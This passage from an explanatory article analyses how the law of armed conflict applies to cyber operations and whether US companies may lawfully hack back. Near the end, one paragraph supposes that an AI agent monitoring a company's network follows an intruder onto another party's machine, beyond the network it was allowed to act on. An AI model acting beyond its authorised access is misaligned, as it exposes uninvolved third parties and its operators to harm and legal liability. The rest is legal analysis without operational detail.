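| France | Yes, because the grid stopped working and its operators had to act to restore it |
| ICRC | Yes, because the operation was designed to disable the system |

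The ICRC argues that because Article 52 lists "neutralisation" alongside destruction and capture, the drafters must have thought that an attack could disable something without damaging it. Critics reply that Article 52 defines what states may attack and presupposes that an attack is taking place. Droege argues more persuasively that, on the narrow view, bombing one house is an attack but cutting off electricity to millions of people is not, an odd result for rules meant to protect civilians. Schmitt, who had earlier required physical damage or human suffering, later accepted that an operation can be an attack if it leaves a system unable to function until someone repairs it.

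A broad definition of attack also has a problem, because it might cover every interruption of an email service. Droege would exclude operations that only block communication, comparing them to jamming a radio broadcast, and include those that disrupt something in the physical world. But she counts disabling a banking system as an attack, and much of what a bank does is exchange messages about money, so her distinction is less clear for banks than for power grids.

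The treaties do not mention data either. In *Wired warfare 3.0* (2019), Schmitt identified whether data is an "object" as one of two debates that will determine how well the law protects civilians. The other is over the meaning of "attack". If data is not an object, an enemy could erase a country's pension records without attacking a civilian object, even if pensioners went unpaid as a result. According to Zhou, participants in discussions have recognised that the protection of certain objects and activities extends to the data they rely on. The status of other civilian data remains disputed. Zhou argues that excluding it would create a serious gap, now that states keep digital records instead of paper ones.

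### Innocent parties, hospitals and neutral states

The committee divided innocent parties into three groups, according to who is responsible for harm to them. It used two invented countries, Zendia and Ruritania, as the enemies.

The first group is people or property that Zendia uses as a shield. Zendia might place civilians around an anti-aircraft site, or launch a cyber attack through a civilian's hijacked computer. If Ruritania strikes back and harms them, Zendia bears some of the responsibility. Ruritania may share it if the harm was excessive compared with the value of the target.

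The second group consists of people whom an attack harms unexpectedly. A Ruritanian aircraft might drop an empty fuel tank that hits a truck in the desert. In the cyber example, an attack on a generator at Zendia's defence ministry sets off a chain of power failures, and hospital patients die. Zendia is not responsible for these deaths, and neither is Ruritania if it took reasonable care. The fuel tank is a better example of unexpected harm than the generator, because a planner who knows that the generator is connected to a wider grid should consider whether the failure will spread. By the committee's own reasoning, any foreseeable deaths count in judging proportionality.

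The third group consists of specially protected places, such as hospitals, that Zendia uses to launch attacks. The committee held that if Zendia puts mortars on a hospital roof or attacks through the hospital's servers, legal responsibility for the resulting harm "falls entirely" on Zendia.

That is too strong. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning from the enemy goes unheeded. Where appropriate, the warning must set a reasonable time limit. The committee's discussion of the hospital omits the duty to warn. If Ruritania disables the servers without warning and patients die, it can't place all the blame on Zendia. A warning may also help in practice, because the hospital's staff might not know about the intrusion and could disconnect the affected machine.

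The committee listed further duties that are hard to reconcile with its claim. Ruritania must take reasonable care to confirm that the attack came from the hospital's computer, since Zendia may have planted false evidence to provoke a strike. It must also try to keep damage from spreading to the rest of the hospital's network. If an attacker remains partly responsible for excessive harm to human shields, patients should receive at least as much consideration. Lin was more careful in 2012, when he asked whether a counterattack on the hospital's systems would be legal but did not answer.

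Lin discussed the rule against perfidy, which forbids fighters to deceive the enemy into granting a military asset special legal protection. Ordinary tricks such as camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful. Disguising the origin of a cyber attack may therefore be permissible, but routing it through a hospital so that the victim will hesitate to respond looks much more like perfidy.

Neutral countries pose a similar problem, because an attack on Zendia may cross their networks without their knowledge. The committee compared this to military aircraft crossing a neutral state's territory, which the state must stop, and to warring states using its telegraph and telephone cables, which a 1907 Hague convention does not require it to stop. The cable analogy seems better for traffic that merely passes through, since the neutral state cannot readily identify it.

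But when attackers control hijacked computers inside the neutral country, Droege argues that the victim must first notify the neutral state and give it reasonable time to act. The victim may then intervene only if the threat is serious and immediate and it has no other feasible and timely option. Without these limits, any hijacked computer in the world could become a target.

### Civilians who take part

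Civilians are immune from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose that immunity only while they are doing so. To test this rule, Lin repeated a scale that the committee had devised:

1. A civilian publishes a notice about a vulnerability in the Linux operating system, and a cyber attack later exploits it.
2. A civilian contractor for the US Defense Department finds that vulnerability on an adversary's system.
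3. A contractor uses it to plant software that does no damage but can do so later on command.
4. A contractor dictates to a military officer the exact commands that activate the software.

Lin did not say where civilians' immunity from attack ends. Under nonbinding guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, civilians lose immunity only if their act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people and objects, the harm follows directly from the act, and the act is designed to support one side against the other. By this test, the person who publishes the notice should keep immunity, since the notice also helps defenders and someone else chooses to exploit it. The contractor who dictates the commands should lose it, because the officer who types them adds almost nothing.

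Whether the two middle cases count as direct participation depends on the operation. Finding a weakness in a particular enemy system for a planned attack resembles scouting a target, while general research does not. Planting the software is probably direct participation if it is an integral part of a specific attack, even though the damage comes later. It is less clear when that participation ends. If the contractor plants the software in March and an officer activates it in June, it is not obvious under the law whether the contractor is still participating directly in April and May.

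Cyber operations can draw physical attacks. *Twenty years on* cites press reports of an Israeli air strike in 2019 on a building that Hamas reportedly used for cyber operations. Civilians who fight may also face criminal prosecution if captured. The first recommendation in the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), which presents a joint report with the Geneva Academy, is that states avoid involving civilians in armed conflict.

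### The Rabkins' case for different rules

Most of these replies try to preserve the existing law. *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (Rabkin and Rabkin, 2012) argues that it is the wrong law for cyber conflict. Armies on land, the Rabkins wrote, gave civilians immunity in exchange for staying out of the fighting. Navies made no such bargain and seized enemy merchant ships, though they tried to spare the crews. Like navies, cyber attackers do not occupy territory and can cause economic harm without killing anyone. The Rabkins would therefore keep humanitarian limits where lives are at stake but not give civilian property complete immunity. They would also revive a form of privateering, in which governments authorise private fighters.

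They thought it might be more prudent to leave military networks alone. An officer who suddenly loses contact with headquarters may react aggressively, and commanders with nuclear weapons may fear losing them unless they use them first. This is their strongest point, and it fits Lin's concern about accidental and inadvertent escalation. But the law of war permits attacks on military networks without requiring them, so a government can follow this advice under the existing rules.

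The naval analogy is weaker. A traditional commerce raider could board a ship, check its nationality and remove the crew before sinking it. The Rabkins acknowledge that this system broke down in the twentieth century, when submarines and aircraft attacked ships they could not search. Someone who disables a payment network is more like the submarine captain, because they cannot check who needs the network to buy medicine. Lin suggests that human rights law might require even a cyber attack enforcing sanctions to allow purchases of food and medicine.

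Their proposal also depends on how the dispute over lost function is resolved. If an operation without physical damage isn't an attack, the law may already allow some of the economic disruption they favour. If the ICRC is right, disabling an enemy's civilian banks would be unlawful unless the banks had become military objectives.

### What states agreed by 2026

In 2012 Droege found it unclear whether China accepted that humanitarian law applied to cyber warfare, and could find no official Russian position. States have since moved closer together on this question. In September 2024 Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa joined the ICRC in launching an initiative to strengthen respect for humanitarian law, and more than 100 states and other participants have discussed cyber operations as part of that initiative. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross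 and Red Crescent, which brings together all states, adopted a resolution affirming that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of digital operations in armed conflict.

There is agreement that the law applies, but what it requires is still unsettled. ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in July, reported an emerging shared understanding that states must respect and protect medical services. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) also expresses particular concern about operations against medical facilities. But the statement urged states to concentrate on non-physical damage and digital data, the two questions Schmitt had identified in 2019.

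The initiative's organisers published a draft guidance document in April 2026 and aimed to finish it by the end of the year. In July the ICRC still described the final version as forthcoming. The ICRC also asked states to agree on practical measures to stop civilian hackers from violating the law, and to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools need additional limits.

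## Whether private companies may hack back

Companies are frequent targets of hostile cyber operations, and Lin noted in 2012 that observers generally blame criminals for most of these. The UN Charter and humanitarian law therefore give companies little guidance on how they may respond, which depends mainly on domestic law. Lin's writing on private victims concerns US law and policy.

### From a company's own network to the attacker's

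Hacking back means entering or disrupting computers outside one's own network in response to an intrusion. Many defensive measures don't involve this. A company can block traffic at its firewall, set up a honeypot (a decoy system for watching intruders) or plant a file that sends an alert when someone opens it. A company that hacks back might search the intruder's computer for evidence, retrieve stolen data or disable the machine.

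The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one intentionally. It has an explicit exception for law enforcement but none for victims. As a rule of thumb, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) write in *Cyber Offense* that companies may generally act inside their own networks but face legal risk once they reach beyond them. The table applies their analysis to five measures.

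| Measure | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| Recording an intruder's traffic on a honeypot | Lawful |
| Planting a file that sends an alert if someone opens it on the company's network | Lawful |
| Letting that file keep reporting after a thief has copied it to another machine | May violate the CFAA |
| Scanning the attacker's network | May violate the CFAA |
| Retrieving data from the attacker's machine, flooding it with traffic or infecting it | Prohibited |

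The planted file is a borderline case. The company may break the law because its file keeps sending reports, even though the thief moved it.

### Three types of self-defence

The National Academies committee distinguished three ways of using force in self-defence. A state may use force to stop an attack in progress or limit its effects. It may strike first because it has good reason to expect an attack it cannot otherwise prevent. Or it may strike after an attack to make further attacks less likely. The committee's example of the third was the American bombing of Libya in 1986, after a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed a US soldier. The United States and many other countries claim a right to all three. Other countries, especially the targets, regard force meant to deter later attacks as illegal reprisal.

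Private persons have less freedom. American common law sometimes permits people to do otherwise illegal things to stop a crime that is happening or about to happen, but it forbids revenge. The committee therefore concluded that a private person may sometimes act to stop an attack in progress but generally may not strike to deter later ones. The usual justification is that the police cannot arrive in time, which covers a homeowner who tackles a burglar but not one who breaks into the burglar's house a week later. In principle, a company might also be allowed to forestall an imminent cyber attack, but it could rarely prove that one was about to begin.

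Since attacks on companies seldom threaten anyone's life, the relevant right is usually defence of property. As of 2009 the committee knew of nobody who had invoked it against a CFAA charge, so it was unclear whether a court would accept that defence.

Even if a court recognized a company's right to hack back to stop an attack, the right might not help much. To stop an attack in progress, a victim needs a route into the machines that control it. To deter future attacks, it only needs to know who was responsible and can then hit anything that belongs to them. The committee made this comparison about states, but a company faces the same problem, and the law generally forbids the easier course. The right to stop an attack also ends when the attack does, so a company that discovers a theft after the thief has left would struggle to justify breaking into the thief's computer to delete the stolen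 files.

### What the 2009 committee proposed

The National Academies committee found that private victims of cyberattacks had few useful options. They could strengthen their defences, but this might mean shutting down services they needed. They could call the police, but an investigation might take months, and it might not be clear whom to call. If Russian gangsters attacked an American firm's office in Japan, for example, the authorities of all three countries might be responsible for investigating. Victims might break the law by investigating the attacker's computer themselves, and probably would by disabling it.

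US Strategic Command claimed authority to neutralise some threats to Defense Department networks, even when the hostile computers were elsewhere. The committee knew of no agency with authority to do the same for companies.

It recommended that the government consider creating an institution from which selected companies could seek immediate relief. A ban on hacking back, or heavier penalties, would not be enough to prevent it entirely, in the committee's view. Its members already knew of companies that had quietly flooded their attackers' machines with traffic. The committee listed several possible elements of a new system without endorsing any of them:

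- Treaties could require states to suppress attacks from their territory quickly. If a state failed to do so, the victim could seek to have the threat neutralised.
- Congress could specify whether defence of property permits a counterattack.
- Congress could also specify whether victims may gather information from an attacker's computer without damaging it.
- The government could neutralise threats on behalf of companies that met certain security standards.

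Some members wanted companies to be able to neutralise attacks themselves, under government regulation. Others thought that weakening the government's monopoly on "cyber violence" would be a serious mistake and would bring victims little relief.

The committee also discussed letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers. Many countries agreed to abolish the practice in 1856, but the United States never did, and its Constitution still gives Congress the power to issue such letters. A modern version could specify when a company may counterattack, how sure it must be of the attacker's identity and how much damage it may do.

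Licensing would make private responses more predictable, but foreign governments might take it as official endorsement. Without rules, a company would follow its own interests and might counterattack over matters the government would rather leave alone. It might also disrupt an American operation against the same attacker. The committee stressed that it was not advocating looser laws, and it thought policymakers might eventually prefer tighter restrictions.

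### Lin's doubts and Baker's reply

In his 2012 article, Lin raised three questions without answering them: how aggressively companies should be allowed to respond to hostile operations, whether the government should respond for them or authorise them to respond themselves, and what responsibility the United States would have if a private response amounted to a use of force.

In February 2013 Lin published *Defining Self-Defense for the Private Sector in Cyberspace*, a short article in World Politics Review. It begins with the US military's policy of "active cyberdefense", which includes offensive actions taken only to mitigate an immediate hostile act. Lin asked how far such operations would help companies, if they help to protect the Defense Department. He concluded that it was "not clear" whether offensive operations would reduce the threat to private victims, or whether the benefits would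 exceed the risks. He was certain, however, that they would raise many difficult legal and policy questions. Wittes (2013), in *Readings*, similarly summarised the argument as being that the problems are clearer than the benefits.

Lin concludes that evidence is missing, which doesn't establish that hacking back fails. The 2009 report gives one reason to doubt that the military's experience would carry over to companies. A government agency is supposed to consider the national interest before it acts, while a company has little reason to. But this concerns the risks to everyone else, and a counterattack that serves only the company's interests might still stop the intrusion.

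Stewart Baker, a lawyer at the firm Steptoe who favoured a greater private role in counterhacking, replied within days. In Steptoe's *A Soft Counterattack On Private Counterhacks* (2013), he called Lin a sceptic and argued that some of his questions were easy. Lin had asked whether companies defending themselves should be able to hire experts, and Baker thought the answer was obviously yes. Lin had also written that international forums "must be identified" where all stakeholders could discuss the issues and seek agreement. Baker objected that if self-defence depended on such an agreement, there would be little left to defend by the time the negotiators finished.

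If companies may hack back at all, Baker is right about hiring experts, since a specialist is less likely than an ordinary IT department to hit the wrong machine. His second objection is weaker. In the passage Baker quotes, Lin calls for discussions but does not say that victims must wait for them to succeed. Seeking agreement also makes practical sense, because Congress can protect an American company from prosecution at home but not in the country where the attacker's computer is located. Just Security's *Hacking Back in Black* cites the cyber-policy scholar James Lewis, who imagined China catching an American firm hacking back and seeking its chief executive's arrest through Interpol. Couzigou adds that international law does not in principle prohibit private hacking back, but does not recognise a right to it either. An American executive would therefore have no such right to cite in a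 Chinese court.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

In 2017 Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, circulated a draft bill to give some victims a defence against prosecution under the CFAA. In *More on the Active Defense Certainty Act*, Lin (2017) welcomed the attempt to clarify a law that the 2009 report had found unclear. He built on an analysis by the law professor Bobby Chesney and raised several problems with the bill's wording.

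The defence was available only to the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion". Chesney had asked whether "persistent" meant one long intrusion or a series. Lin added the case of an attacker who uses a different malicious program each time, perhaps for a different purpose. Chesney thought that flooding a system with traffic was probably not an "intrusion", because the attacker never penetrates the system. Lin argued that it was, because the attacker's data must enter the system to overload it.

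More importantly, the draft was ambiguous about what the victim could do. It allowed access to the attacker's computer to gather information to identify the criminal "or to disrupt continued unauthorized activity". This could mean that a victim could break in and turn off the attack, or that it could only gather information there and would have to use it to stop the attack in some other way.

Lin was also concerned about innocent people. The draft defined the attacker as the "source" of the intrusion, which might mean the person behind it or the owner of the last hijacked computer in the chain, such as somebody's grandmother. Chesney read it as covering every computer in the chain. Lin was less convinced, because that reading would treat the grandmother and the criminal alike, and he wanted to allow stronger action against the criminal. He also found that the draft imposed no general duty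 to take care. It denied protection to victims who destroyed data, injured people or threatened public safety, but a victim might wilfully damage a third party's device without doing any of these.

Lin's support for clarifying the law did not amount to support for hacking back, since he ended by observing that Congress could also clarify it by banning active defence outright. He suggested that people who thought active defence would "muddy the waters more" should campaign for a ban.

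Graves and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a revised bill in October 2017. According to Just Security, it still left "persistent" undefined. It listed three purposes for entering the attacker's computer, each introduced by the words "to gather information in order to". This wording favours the narrower of Lin's two readings, under which the victim could not turn off the attack from inside the attacker's computer. But the bill also excluded measures that caused particular kinds of disruption, which suggests that its drafters expected some victims to do more than gather information.

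The revised bill did draw the distinction Lin wanted, between the attacker's computer and an "intermediary computer" that the attacker had used but did not own or control. Victims could carry out reconnaissance on an intermediary computer, but could not intentionally gain "intrusive or remote access" to it. It is hard to see how they could carry out reconnaissance without such access, unless the owner consented. The bill therefore did not make clear what a victim could do to the grandmother's computer.

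The protection was also limited to criminal charges, so an injured third party could still sue. It did not change state hacking laws or federal wiretapping law. But any victim could use it, even an inexperienced one, whereas a George Washington University study had suggested licensing a small number of skilled firms.

The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), an entry in a database of legislation. Graves introduced another version in June 2019, which also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019).

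### When a state is responsible for private hacking

To prevent reckless counterattacks, the October 2017 bill required victims to notify the FBI before acting and let them submit their plans for review. In *Would the United States Be Responsible for Private Hacking?*, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that the review could make the US government legally responsible for what companies did.

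The United States accepts as binding the rule that a private person's conduct counts as a state's own if that person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applies this rule strictly, requiring that the state had "effective control" of, or gave instructions for, each operation in which the violations occurred. Eichensehr argued that the FBI's review would meet even this standard, because officials would assess plans one at a time and could suggest technical improvements. If a company then violated international law, the foreign state could take countermeasures against the United States, such as hacking government computers or suspending a treaty obligation.

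Her argument is strongest where the FBI redesigns an operation or can veto it. It is weaker where a company only gives notice, or receives advice and ignores it, since advice is not obviously control. Even so, if she is right, Congress faces an awkward choice. *Hacking Back in Black* recommended making the FBI's approval mandatory, which would exclude some reckless operations but give the government more responsibility for the rest.

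Eichensehr also partly answers the question Lin asked in 2012. If a company used force under the US government's direction, the United States would have used force and would need a justification under the Charter. If the company acted alone, its conduct would not normally count as the government's, but the foreign state might not believe that it had acted alone. The 2009 committee warned that the state could even take an American denial as evidence of complicity.

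### US law and policy in 2026

American law still gives companies little room to hack back. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA by ruling that using an authorised account for an improper purpose does not in itself violate the act. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that this ruling helps a victim who enters an attacker's system without any authorisation. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lets companies monitor and defend their own networks, but does not permit operations against an attacker's network.

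The same boundary applies when a company uses artificial intelligence. If it finds a weakness in ransomware with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws by itself, it may use the discovery to repair its own computers but not to attack the criminals' servers. An AI agent that monitors a company's network might also follow an intruder onto someone else's machine without recognising that it has left the network. The company could be liable even if no employee had decided to hack back.

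Some companies have used the courts as a lawful alternative. In 2013 Microsoft worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt a network of hijacked computers that had stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it obtained an emergency court order to disable the addresses of servers controlling another such network, Trickbot. Google used court-authorised seizures of Internet domains in 2026 against IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through other people's connections. Such court orders provide some of the relief that the 2009 committee wanted, and a judge decides whether the company may act. They are less useful to a victim that needs help within minutes, or whose attacker relies on servers that American courts cannot reach.

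In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a statement of intent whose incentives will probably require changes in the law. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

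Other proposals would have companies work under government coordination. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part I Operations* (2026) recommends a corps of leading private security firms and a council under the national cyber director to coordinate joint campaigns. This would avoid the free-for-all that critics saw in the 2017 bill. But the more closely officials directed the firms, the stronger the case for holding the United States responsible under the rule Eichensehr described.

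In May 2026 Raghavan and colleagues advised companies not to disable an attacker's systems by technical means unless they had explicit government authorisation or were working with law enforcement. They also pointed to the risk of retaliation. When the FBI and its partners disrupted the Chinese hacking operation Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised their target was the FBI. A company acting alone could not count on hackers backing down in this way.
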